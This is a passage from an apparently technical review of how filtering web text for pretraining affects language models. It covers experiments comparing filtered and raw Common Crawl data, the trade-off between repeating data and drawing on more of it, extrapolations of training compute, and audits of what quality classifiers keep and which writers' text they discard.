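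Halawi and colleagues traced part of the drop in accuracy after wrong examples to attention heads, the components that carry information forward from earlier tokens. Some heads in the later layers attended to the labels of similar examples and made the model more likely to repeat them. Removing five heads, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 39% of the accuracy gap between prompts with wrong examples and prompts with correct ones across 14 datasets. It barely changed accuracy after correct examples.

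The repeated answers in *Pigeonholing* look like the same general copying, because models repeated good answers too. When the conversation already contained five copies of a correct program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote identical programs in all 50 attempts on three of five problems. Models learn to copy from context during training, and they can learn this from good text as well as bad, since names and phrases recur in almost any document. Filtering out bad examples might therefore do little to stop the copying.

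Errors that appear after a clean prompt are better evidence of a learned habit than errors that appear after a flawed one. CodeGen sometimes wrote print statements without parentheses, as Python 2 allowed. Ding and colleagues had discarded every file whose context was not valid Python 3, so the model can't have copied this from a statement in the prompt. It must have learned the form in training, though from code that was correct when people wrote it. The mistake appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 completions.

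For most of the other errors, nobody can tell the two explanations apart without the training data, and Jesse and colleagues note that none of their models' developers had published it. A direct test would repeat the Semgrep experiment with buggy prompts. If the clean-data model's output got worse by as much as the full-data model's, the deleted functions would not be the cause of the decline.

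## Pretraining on filtered and unfiltered web text compared

Several teams have pretrained models on the same Common Crawl text with and without a filter. These are smaller versions of an experiment that outsiders can't run on commercial models, whose training data is secret. Filtering helps when the model learns more from the pages that replace the removed ones than it would have learned from the removed pages. If the good pages run out, they have to be repeated, and at some point the model learns more from a new mediocre page than from another pass over a good one.

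### A fixed budget and two datasets

Suppose a developer has a loose set of 100 billion tokens and a strict set containing the best 10 billion of them. The first time the model reads a token, it is worth 1 unit on average if it comes from the loose set and 2 if it comes from the strict set. Each further reading is worth 80% of the one before. These numbers are invented. The table shows the total value, in billions of units, of using a training budget on each set.

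| Training budget (tokens) | Readings of the strict set | Value of the strict set | Readings of the loose set | Value of the loose set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 40 billion | 4 | 59 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 100 billion | 10 | 89 | 1 | 100 |
| 400 billion | 40 | 100 | 4 | 295 |

The strict set is better until the model has read it about eight times. With an unlimited budget, the strict set's value can reach at most 100, while the loose set's can reach 500. On these assumptions, a filter helps at every budget only if the pages it removes are worthless or harmful.

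Real text loses less of its value when repeated a few times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which training for up to four epochs on the same data was almost as good as training on new data. The gains from further repetition shrank quickly.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, fitted a formula for this decline to 27 training runs. If a document contains an amount of information $I$, a model that reads it $T$ times learns

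$$I\,\log(K)\left(1-e^{-\lambda T/\log K}\right)$$

where $K$ is the total number of training tokens and $\lambda$ depends on the size of the model. They sorted web text into bands by quality score and compared two training sets for a model with 850 million parameters. One repeated the best 5% of the text about 16 times and the other about 10 times, filling the remaining space with lower-scoring pages. The two models did equally well early on, but the one with more repetition improved more slowly and finished with a worse loss. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the formula recommended taking half of the training tokens from the best 5% of the text and nearly all of the rest from the next 15%.

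Researchers first showed this trade-off clearly with models that match images to captions. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) started from 128 million captioned images and applied a popular filter that kept about 10% of them. When training covered 128 million samples, the filter raised average accuracy by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million samples, when the model had seen each filtered image about 35 times, the unfiltered images gave better results. Similarly, with a second filter, keeping the top 10–20% of images was best for short training runs, and keeping 40% was best for long ones.

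Goyal and colleagues concluded that developers should know how much compute training will use before choosing how strict a filter should be. The figure of 35 readings probably doesn't carry over to text generators, because the models in their study learn by comparing captioned images with one another, so doubling the dataset quadruples the number of possible comparisons.

### One pool and five filters

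In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto asked which text dataset gives the best model when compute is unlimited. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The token counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Filter | Pages it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
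| Stop words | Those with at least two very common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Those without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Those that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Those that pass the three filters above and some similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | The RefinedWeb pages that a quality classifier rates highest, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

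The researchers trained models of several sizes, from 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on each dataset and for varying lengths, up to about 100 billion tokens, or some 150 epochs of the full pool. They also tuned the weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero and makes it less likely to memorise repeated text. Their main measure was the average loss on three collections of fairly clean text: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of machine-written textbooks and stories. None of the three resembles raw Common Crawl, so the test didn't favour the unfiltered pool.

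With little compute, the unfiltered pool gave the worst results of the six datasets. The model with 15 million parameters never did better on the pool than on data from any of the four looser filters, and its results showed no trend toward doing so. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the pool than on data from any of the five filters once they were trained long enough, and larger models reached this point earlier. The largest model reached the lowest loss in the experiment, 3.37, when trained on the pool, and a still larger model would probably have done better. Scores on three multiple-choice benchmarks followed roughly the same pattern, with much more noise.

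Perhaps the most surprising result is that filtering for English did worse than not filtering. The filter removed nearly three quarters of the tokens, most of them presumably in other languages, and the tests were in English. Either the foreign pages helped or the classifier removed a good deal of useful English, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The comparison with DCLM-Baseline looks unfair because a model with a billion parameters can learn very little from 14 million tokens, however good they are. Mohri and colleagues repeated it with 100 million tokens from the same filter, more than the RefinedWeb version contained, and training on the unfiltered pool still gave better results. But all of these datasets are tiny for models of this size, and discarding text should hurt most when text is scarce.

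### Adding junk to the pool

The same researchers then made the pool worse on purpose. In one test, they added documents made of random strings, drawn from 10,000 invented "words" of three to eight letters. In another, they added real web pages from outside the sample with all their words shuffled, up to eight times the size of the pool. At that maximum, only about a tenth of the documents were intact.

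Any amount of junk text made the smallest model worse. The gap closed as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion tokens of training, most of the models trained with shuffled pages overtook the one trained on the pool alone. The exception was the model trained with eight times as much shuffled text, which was still behind when training stopped at 100 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues expect that it would have caught up with more training. Models trained with random strings generally came close to the pool-only model without beating it, although random strings at 20% helped slightly, perhaps by reducing memorisation.

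The shuffled pages were new to the model. A page about France still mentions Paris when its words are out of order, so the model can learn that the two are connected. By 11 billion tokens, the model without junk had trained on the same 670 million tokens about 16 times. The result therefore shows that damaged new text can help a model more than repeating intact old text, but it doesn't show that shuffled pages would help a developer who still had new, intact ones.

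### Larger pools and the estimate for all of Common Crawl

A pool of 670 million tokens is a tiny fraction of the web, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between raw text and RefinedWeb with pools of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each combination of pool and model size, they looked for the point at which the model trained on raw text first beat the best result from training on RefinedWeb for any length of time.

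For the model with 1 billion parameters, raw text overtook RefinedWeb after about one epoch on the 670-million-token pool, three on a 2-billion-token pool and ten on the 10-billion-token pool. The training needed grew about 150-fold while the pool grew 15-fold. For a model with 80 million parameters, raw text overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest pool but apparently never would on the largest. Larger models needed fewer epochs, so a developer with a bigger pool also needs a bigger model for raw text to outperform filtered text.

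They then extrapolated to all of the Common Crawl text in DataComp-LM, a pool of 240 trillion tokens. One estimate assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, and the other assumed four epochs. In both, raw text would overtake RefinedWeb at about $10^{30}$ FLOPs.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the two versions describe very different models. By the usual approximation, which *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also uses, training compute is

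$$C \approx 6ND$$

for $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens. At $10^{30}$ FLOPs, the first version implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters that reads the pool some 42 times. The second implies about 170 trillion parameters.

Known training runs use far less compute than the crossing point. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest it knows of, at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOPs. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly $10^{27}$ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The crossing point is therefore about 1,000 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra and at least 10,000 times that of most of the 2026 Claude models.

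Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take a little over four years. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast of $10^{29}$ FLOPs by 2030, which would still be only a tenth of the compute needed. The Claude figures also suggest that a company can reach the frontier without increasing its compute fivefold a year.

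The $10^{30}$ figure is a rough guess for several reasons. The 1-billion-parameter model reached the crossing on the 10-billion-token pool at about $6\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, so the extrapolation covers a factor of more than a billion. Losses sometimes began to rise again after 100 or more epochs, in which case the curves for raw and filtered text might never cross. Bigger pools also contain less new text than their size suggests. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that near-duplicates made up 33% of one DCLM-Baseline dataset and 83% of another built from 20 times as much of the crawl. Finally, the estimate covers only RefinedWeb, and a better filter could keep its advantage over raw text for longer.

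Training time could be as much of an obstacle as compute. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on repeated data works best with small batches, so the model sees less text per update and needs more updates in sequence. The paper extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion distinct tokens could need over 20 years to get close to its best result.

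### Strict German data read several times

German has far less web text than English, so the trade-off between strict filtering and variety arises sooner. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, started from 496 million German web pages that had already been deduplicated and given some basic filtering. They trained three classifiers to score each page for coherence, information and educational value. About 5% of the pages passed all three, giving a strict set of 28 billion tokens.

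Every model had a training budget of 100 billion tokens. One model with 350 million parameters made one pass over a random sample of the pages, and another made about 3.6 passes over the strict set. The table shows their average accuracy on six German benchmarks, along with results for other selections.

| Training data | Distinct tokens | Epochs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 100 billion | 1 | 34.4 |
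| Coherent pages | 100 billion | 1 | 36.5 |
| Informative pages | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| Educational pages | 33 billion | 3.0 | 38.6 |
| Strict set (all three) | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| An outside team's filtered set | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.1 |

Removing incoherent pages brought over 40% of the gain without any repetition. The outside team's set did worse than random pages, which shows that strict filtering isn't enough if it picks the wrong text. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the weaker models the outside team used to judge quality. The pages in that set were also shorter, averaging about 300 tokens compared with almost 800 in the random sample.

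The strict set outperformed random pages in every comparison. With 1 billion parameters, the gap was 5.1 points instead of 4.9. When the training budget doubled to 200 billion tokens, the smaller model went through the strict set 7.2 times and still beat a model trained on random pages without repeats. The larger model gained 2.1 points from this extra repetition, more than twice as much as the smaller one. Switching from random pages to the strict set halfway through training gave worse results than using the strict set from the beginning.

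The strict model's lead looks somewhat larger than it is, for two reasons. Each dataset had its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and the strict set's tokenizer used about 11% fewer tokens per word on its own training text, so the strict model read more words for the same number of tokens. The benchmarks also favor educational pages. The strict model's biggest gain, 9.5 points, was on easy school science questions, while the model trained on the coherent pages did slightly better on a test of following a story.

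In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on English examples of good and bad text, then used it to filter French, German and Chinese text. Filtering improved models in those languages by 2 to 4%.

### Repeating good datasets and good documents

Fang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in English with larger models. Their loose set was RefinedWeb, which Mohri and colleagues counted among the strict ones, and their strict set was DCLM-Baseline, roughly the best tenth of it. Ten epochs of the strict set beat one epoch of the loose set at several compute budgets, provided that they adjusted the weight decay. These are the scores on 22 tasks for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens in total from the strict set:

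| Epochs | Standard weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Training for ten epochs reduced performance by 6.1 points with the standard setting but by only 2.7 with the best setting for each run. Keeping the setting fixed would therefore exaggerate the harm from repetition and make loose filters look better than they are. Mohri and colleagues also tuned the setting, so a fixed setting can't explain their different conclusion.

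A developer can also repeat individual documents instead of a whole dataset. DCLM-Baseline contains many near-copies, and pages with more copies tend to be better. Fang and colleagues removed the copies and then decided how many times each document should appear. In one test, they needed 138 billion tokens, but their 280-billion-token set had so many duplicates that it contained less distinct text than that. Sampling the set with its duplicates gave a score of 34.1. Repeating every distinct document equally gave 40.4, as did taking five copies of only the best ones. Using up to five copies of top documents and fewer of weaker ones gave the best score, 41.2. When good text was plentiful, one copy of each top document worked best.

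The differences between the last three methods are small, but they are consistent with the recommendation from *InfoLaw*. When good text is scarce, training most often on the best pages, less often on weaker ones, and never on the worst seems to work better than a sharp cut-off.

### Why the results differ

The comparisons disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they cover different amounts of text and training. The table shows how much text each model had for its size, measured in distinct tokens per parameter and calculated from the published dataset and model sizes.

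| Experiment | Distinct tokens per parameter, strict set | Distinct tokens per parameter, loose set | Epochs on the loose set | Better set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, 350 million parameters | 80 | 286 | 1 | Strict |
| German, 1 billion parameters | 28 | 100 | 1 | Strict |
| Fang and colleagues, 12.6 billion parameters | 2 | 20 | 1 | Strict |
| Mohri and colleagues, 1 billion parameters, large pool | 1.3 | 10 | About 10 | Loose |
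| Mohri and colleagues, 1 billion parameters, small pool | 0.09 | 0.67 | About 1 | Loose |

The usual rule of thumb for using compute efficiently is about 20 training tokens per parameter. The German strict set met that without repetition, so repeating it added training beyond the guideline. Neither the German team nor Fang and colleagues trained long enough to use up the loose set, but Mohri and colleagues did when they trained for ten epochs on their large pool. In their small pool, the strict set had less than one token for every ten parameters, and training on it gave worse results than even a single pass over the raw text.

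Fang and colleagues expected this reversal, writing that if data were much scarcer than compute, repeating the strictly filtered set many times would probably be worse than repeating the loosely filtered set a few times. They also found that strictly filtered data tolerates more repetition when a model has more training tokens per parameter. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports the same for repeated data in general.

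A larger model uses up a small dataset faster, so a strict filter hurts it more. It is also better at separating junk from good text, as the low-rank model in the theory section predicts, so training on raw pages hurts it less. A small model with plenty of good text should therefore have a strict filter, while a very large model with more compute than text should have a loose one, or possibly none. For a company training at $10^{26}$ or $10^{27}$ FLOPs on English text, these results favour filtering, with some repetition of the best pages.

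### What average loss misses about copying

Almost all of these comparisons measure loss or benchmark accuracy. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant. The German study is a partial exception, since Aynetdinov and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the same instructions and had three judge models mark 1,000 written answers from each. Among the 350-million-parameter models with the larger budget, 19.7% of answers were correct after training on the strict set and 11.2% after training on random pages. This is evidence of better output, but it doesn't show which faults became rarer or whether the models had copied them from the web.

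A model can have a very low average loss and still reproduce low-quality text from its training data. As noted in the theory section, shuffled pages didn't help the 330-million-parameter model predict a page's first token, where there is no earlier text to show whether the page is intact. Two thirds of the model's training text was shuffled.

This uncertainty costs very little. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the training documents is junk and the model fits the mixture perfectly, its extra loss on a good document is at most

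$$\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If two thirds of the training text is junk, the junk can add at most $\log 3$, or about 1.1, to the loss on an entire clean document. Over 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.001 per token, so even a small benefit from the extra text would outweigh it. But without a prompt, the same model would produce shuffled words two times out of three.

Mohri and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, since people rarely use a model without a prompt. But a prompt may not help with a false statement in normal prose, and the average loss barely reflects such errors. In the earlier example, where 20% of pages call Sydney the capital of Australia, giving Canberra a probability of only 80% adds 0.22 to the loss on one token. This raises the average loss over a 1,000-token page by about 0.0002.

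It is still unclear how common such errors are on the web. Mohri and colleagues searched for pages by keyword and had a language model check whether each page supported or contradicted the right answer to an exam question. The model found no contradictions for world religions. For astronomy, college biology and medical genetics, contradicting pages made up 6% to 8% of those that did either. At that rate, a generator sampling at a temperature of 1 could repeat the error about one time in 15, if nothing else on the pages marked it as an error.

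None of the five filters checks facts, so they may not reduce that rate, just as Longpre and colleagues' quality filter did not reduce toxic output. To find out whether raw web text makes a large model copy more errors, someone would have to give the same prompts to pairs of models like those of Mohri and colleagues and count the errors in their answers.

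## Audits of what quality filters keep and discard

Comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered text shows whether a filter helps, but not which pages it removes. To find out, researchers run filters on text they already know something about, such as school newspapers or medical abstracts, and check what the filters keep. Most of these audits are of quality classifiers, which are better at removing junk than at ranking the remaining text.

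### Stricter filtering and falling accuracy

GPT-3's developers discarded about 98.7% of their Common Crawl data. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested whether such strict filtering is a good idea. He used the same kind of filter, with a public collection of pages popular on Reddit as the trusted set, and made six training sets. The mildest setting discarded 41% of documents and the strictest 93%. Gao drew on more raw text for the stricter settings, so every set came to 40 gigabytes. He then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set.

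Average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter became stricter, and on almost every task some milder setting beat the strictest one. A shortage of text can't explain the fall, because all six sets were the same size.

Gao attributes the drop in accuracy to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people optimise for it. If a page's score is its true quality plus an error unrelated to that quality, the highest-scoring pages include many whose errors inflate their scores. This alone need not lower accuracy, because if the errors follow a bell curve, choosing higher-scoring pages still raises average quality, but by less than the scores suggest.

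In a second experiment, Gao trained one classifier to recognise text that resembles books and another to recognise text that resembles abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, and ran both on the filtered sets. The share of book-like pages stayed about level until the filter discarded roughly 60% of documents, and then dropped sharply. The share of pages like medical abstracts began to drop earlier. This suggests that the filter was also removing good writing of kinds that Reddit users rarely link to.

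Accuracy also fell on a test based on novels and on one based on PubMed, but only at somewhat stricter filter settings than those at which the matching kind of text declined. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Several of the 13 tasks were too hard for these models to show any trend, and Gao did not expect the best setting to carry over to other classifiers.

### What a classifier's score measures

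*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* explains why a classifier can reject pages that resemble its trusted set. Let $p_T(x)$ be the density of documents like $x$ in the trusted set, meaning how common they are there, and let $p_P(x)$ be their density in the pool. A perfectly trained classifier that sees equal numbers of documents from each gives $x$ the score

$$s(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_T(x)+p_P(x)}$$

The filter's score depends only on the ratio of a document's density in the trusted set to its density in the pool. Suppose one document has a density of 2 in the trusted set and 1 in the pool. Its ratio is 2 and its score is 0.67. Another has densities of 1 and 0.1, which give a ratio of 10 and a score of 0.91. The filter ranks the second document higher because documents like it are so rare in the pool, even though they are only half as common in the trusted set as documents like the first.

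The researchers filtered a large web dataset with five trusted sets and trained 350-million-parameter models on the top-scoring pages. As the filter became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose. Loss on the trusted set fell at first and then rose for every trusted set except ARC-Easy itself. With two of the sets, OpenOrca (answers written by AI models) and KnowledgePile (web text rich in facts), the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered dataset.

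The researchers then divided the trusted set, KnowledgePile, into ten equal parts by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the top part but sharply raised it on the bottom part. Trusted documents that look like ordinary web pages get low scores, and a strict filter removes the web pages that resemble them, so the model never learns to predict them. Removing those pages seems to matter little for the ARC-Easy benchmark, since the highest-scoring documents were also the most similar to its questions.

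Another method chooses web pages to match the trusted set as a whole. With OpenOrca as the trusted set, it gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but lower benchmark accuracy.

The researchers also argue that training on filtered data can beat training on the trusted text itself, even when trusted text is plentiful. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web pages and treated these as a new trusted set. A model trained on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a new classifier to recognise the set, and a model trained on the 1% of pages it scored highest reached 53.8%. But the "trusted set" was itself filtered web text, so the experiment mostly compares a loose filter with a strict one and doesn't show that filtered web pages beat carefully edited text.

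They test whether a score tracks quality at all by using pairs of datasets, one rated clean and one rated dirty. They train a model on each and measure both models' loss on dirty text. With perfect training, the model trained on dirty text would always do at least as well, because its training data is the same kind of text. If the model trained on clean text does better anyway, clean text must be easier to learn from, and a developer with enough of it has no reason to use the dirty text.

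Shuffled text mostly passed this test. The researchers made versions of the web dataset that differed in the share of documents whose tokens were shuffled. Training on a version with fewer shuffled documents usually gave a lower loss on the versions with more, although training on entirely intact text did not. Classifier scores failed the test; with OpenOrca as the trusted set, training on pages from the middle of the ranking gave a lower loss on the top 5% than training on the top 5% itself.

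The test measures how easy text is to learn from, not whether it is free of faults. A filter that removed exactly the pages with false statements would probably fail the test too, because a model that has never read a particular mistake predicts it badly.

Classifiers can also pick up features unrelated to quality. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on them gave higher scores to short pages. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca documents in the training data did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when the researchers compared those documents with web pages of similar length. The classifier trained on KnowledgePile had no such bias.

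### From 100.8 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering at a commercial scale in unusual detail. For Beam, its first model with downloadable weights, the company started with 245 billion web pages, removed exact copies, and used small classifiers to separate mathematics, code and other scientific or technical text (STEM) from general English. The table shows how many trillions of tokens remained after each later step.

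| Type of web text | At the start | After removing near-duplicates | After fixed rules | After a quality classifier | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 100.8 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 | 7% |
| STEM | 6.9 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 33% |
| Code | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 (no classifier) | 35% |

Most of the general English text that the company removed (57%) was near-duplicates. Fixed rules removed another 34%, and the quality classifier only 9%. Together, these steps cut the text from 100.8 to 6.7 trillion tokens.

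To choose its rules, the company had a judge model rate a sample of pages from 0 to 4. It then calculated the efficiency of each candidate rule, which is the rise in the average rating divided by the share of tokens removed:

$$e=\frac{\bar q_{\text{kept}}-\bar q_{\text{all}}}{r}$$

For example, a rule that removes 20% of the tokens and raises the average rating from 2.0 to 2.3 has an efficiency of 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. Removing pages at random has an expected efficiency of zero. Staff read examples of what each leading rule would remove before adopting one, and stopped adding rules when the gains became too small.

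The company built separate rules for each type of text because the standard ones worked poorly on technical pages. It found that the Gopher rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each category of the technical web text it finally selected, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. This comparison shows how much the standard rules' selections differ from the company's, but not how much worse a model would be without that text.

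*CuraWeb* reports the same problem. One standard rule drops a page when too few of its characters are letters. This catches garbled text but also pages full of equations. *CuraWeb* lowers the required share from 80% to 26%, loosens or removes several other rules, and exempts pages on mathematics, science and code from the rules entirely. The standard thresholds would have kept 12.7 billion of the 39.1 billion documents, while the revised rules kept 34.2 billion. A later model-based filter removed about a third of these, so the looser rules probably let in a good deal of poor text.

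Reflection AI also tested two popular public classifiers, one from DataComp-LM and one from FineWeb-Edu, against its own quality labels. The first two rows of the table give the chance that a classifier scores a good page above a bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last row gives a rank correlation, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means the same order.

| Test | DataComp-LM | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection AI |
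|---|---|---|---|
| Typical web pages | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Hand-picked difficult pages | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Ranking of about 100 pages | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

The comparison favours the company's classifier because the company provided the labels for all three tests and trained its classifier on several hundred thousand labels from its own judge model. The developers of the other two classifiers had different aims. FineWeb-Edu's classifier rates educational value, so it could reasonably give a low score to a well-written page on a taboo subject, which is one of the kinds of page in the difficult set. The table is good evidence that "quality" classifiers measure different things, but weak evidence about which is best.

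A training experiment gives the company's classifier better support. The company ranked the same English text with each classifier and trained models of several sizes on the results. Models trained on text ranked by DataComp-LM's classifier needed, on average, 1.35 times as much compute to reach the same loss on general web text as models trained on text ranked by the company's classifier. But the company chose the texts on which it measured the loss.

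How strict to be is a separate choice, and a small change in the cut-off can greatly change how much text is kept. *GneissWeb* (2025) notes that lowering FineWeb-Edu's minimum score from 3 to 2 roughly quadruples the text kept, to 5.4 trillion tokens. Reflection AI divided the English text that had passed its rules into 20 equal-sized tiers by classifier score. It then trained models on only the top few tiers, repeating text as needed to keep the total amount of training text the same. The smallest models did best with the top three tiers, or 15% of the text, and the largest with the top six, or 30%.

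Beam was much larger than any model in this experiment, so the company assumed the trend would continue and kept nine tiers, or 45%, without testing that choice at full size. It also repeated better tiers more often, up to about twice, which saved roughly 10% of the compute compared with using all nine equally.

In its scaling experiments, the company shrinks the available text along with the model, so that small models repeat text about as often as the final one will. More repetition therefore probably doesn't explain the wider selection at larger sizes. The larger models may have been better at learning from mixed text, as the theory of limited capacity predicts. However, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found no clear link between compute and the best cut-off. Its models were smaller, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, and never repeated text.

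### Whose writing passes

A filter trained on Wikipedia, books and popular web pages may also favor writers from some backgrounds over others. To test this, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) built a close copy of GPT-3's classifier in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and ran it on 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. They could match the articles to census data for each school's area.

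School newspapers from richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores on average. Each factor had a small effect when the researchers held the others constant. Doubling the median home value raised the average score by about one point out of 100, as did a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. But the effects add up. One school might be in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs \$800,000, and an otherwise similar school in a fully rural county where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs \$100,000. By the published estimates, the first school's newspaper would score about 12 points higher.

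Under GPT-3's random rule for keeping pages, a page with a score of 0.52 had a 2.9% chance of staying in the dataset, and a page with a score of 0.40 had a 1.5% chance. If GPT-3's own classifier behaved like the copy, this 0.12 difference in score could roughly double a page's chance of being kept.

Some of the gap might reflect real differences in writing or editing, since the researchers had no separate measure of the articles' quality. The school and area data also explained only 14% of the variation in average scores between schools. Subject and style had larger effects on individual articles. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. The OpenOrca classifier has the opposite bias on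 length, although both classifiers work by comparing web pages with a trusted set.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with three other standards of quality. News articles from unreliable outlets scored as well as those from reliable ones. Among 12,100 essays from an English exam, the correlation between the filter's score and the examiners' mark was only 0.12, and the essay question predicted the filter's score much better than the mark did. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than fiction and non-fiction. The news result matters most for models' copying of low-quality text, because it means a filter of this kind can remove a great deal of text without making false claims any rarer in what remains.

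Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, extended this kind of audit to newer filters. They studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. In it, "He be driving" means that he drives regularly. Most of the 16 language, toxicity and quality filters they tested were more likely to keep text in the English associated with white Americans than text in African American Language. The difference was especially clear for social media posts and song lyrics.

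They found a similar pattern in finished datasets. They classified about 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb as African American Language, but only 0.0009% of those in its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, a more than thirtyfold drop. C4 used a much simpler filter, which removed every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. By the published counts, this removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those in African American Language.

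These counts come from an automatic classifier that makes many mistakes. When three speakers of African American Language read a sample from C4, they found features of the language in fewer than half of the documents the classifier had picked out. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The readers also considered some of the genuine examples unsuitable for training, for instance because they reinforced stereotypes, but rarely agreed on which ones. Neither Deas and colleagues nor Gururangan and colleagues trained language models on the filtered text, so their audits don't show how filtering changes a model's writing.

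### Filters and benchmark questions

The choice of filter affects which benchmark scores improve. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes models each trained on 350 billion tokens from one of two filtered datasets, FineWeb-Edu or DataComp-LM. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on tests of school and exam knowledge, and the DataComp-LM model did better on two tests of common sense. A model trained on a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DataComp-LM nearly matched the better of the two on most of these tests.

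In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid choosing data that suit benchmarks. Their filter rated pages for accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness instead of educational value. They used it to train French and English models of up to 24 billion parameters. The models scored below most others of similar size on benchmarks, but a judge model tended to rate their continuations of ordinary texts above those of the other models in both languages.

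This is one of the few results on pretraining filters that concerns generated text, and it suggests that benchmarks can miss an improvement in writing. But the models in the comparison differed in much more than their filters. In a controlled test, Godey and colleagues trained four small models on 50 billion tokens each. The two that did best on benchmarks were trained on FineWeb-Edu and on the top 10% of pages by Godey and colleagues' own filter, so that filter may not be why the final models scored low.

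Researchers have found that quality classifiers tend to give very high scores to web pages that contain leaked benchmark questions. If a filter keeps 5% of all pages but every leaked question, the questions become 20 times as common in the training data. The model may then score higher on the benchmark because it has seen the answers.

To see how much leaked test questions could matter, Godey and colleagues deliberately continued training their models on benchmark test questions. The models then scored competitively with others, but their writing became moderately worse. Even when test questions made up to 75% of the training mixture, the models only modestly outperformed comparable open ones. The few leaked questions in a normal web dataset are therefore unlikely to account for most of the gain from filtering.

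### Removing lines instead of whole pages

Most filters keep or reject an entire page, so a good article can be discarded because of the cookie notice and menus around it. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, describe a pipeline that deletes individual lines instead. Eleven rules identify lines such as cookie notices, navigation links, counts of likes and shares, requests to subscribe, and standalone dates. If this removes more than 5% of a page's words, the pipeline drops the whole page.

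The team compared four versions of the pipeline on the same web data. They trained a separate 530-million-parameter model on 10.6 billion tokens from each version and averaged each model's scores on nine benchmarks.

| Filtering | Tokens kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Web address and language only | 42.4 billion | 41.76 |
| With standard rules for whole pages | 23.4 billion | 44.24 |
| With some line removal and extra page rules | 21.0 billion | 44.68 |
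| With more line removal and no banned-word list | 27.2 billion | 45.45 |

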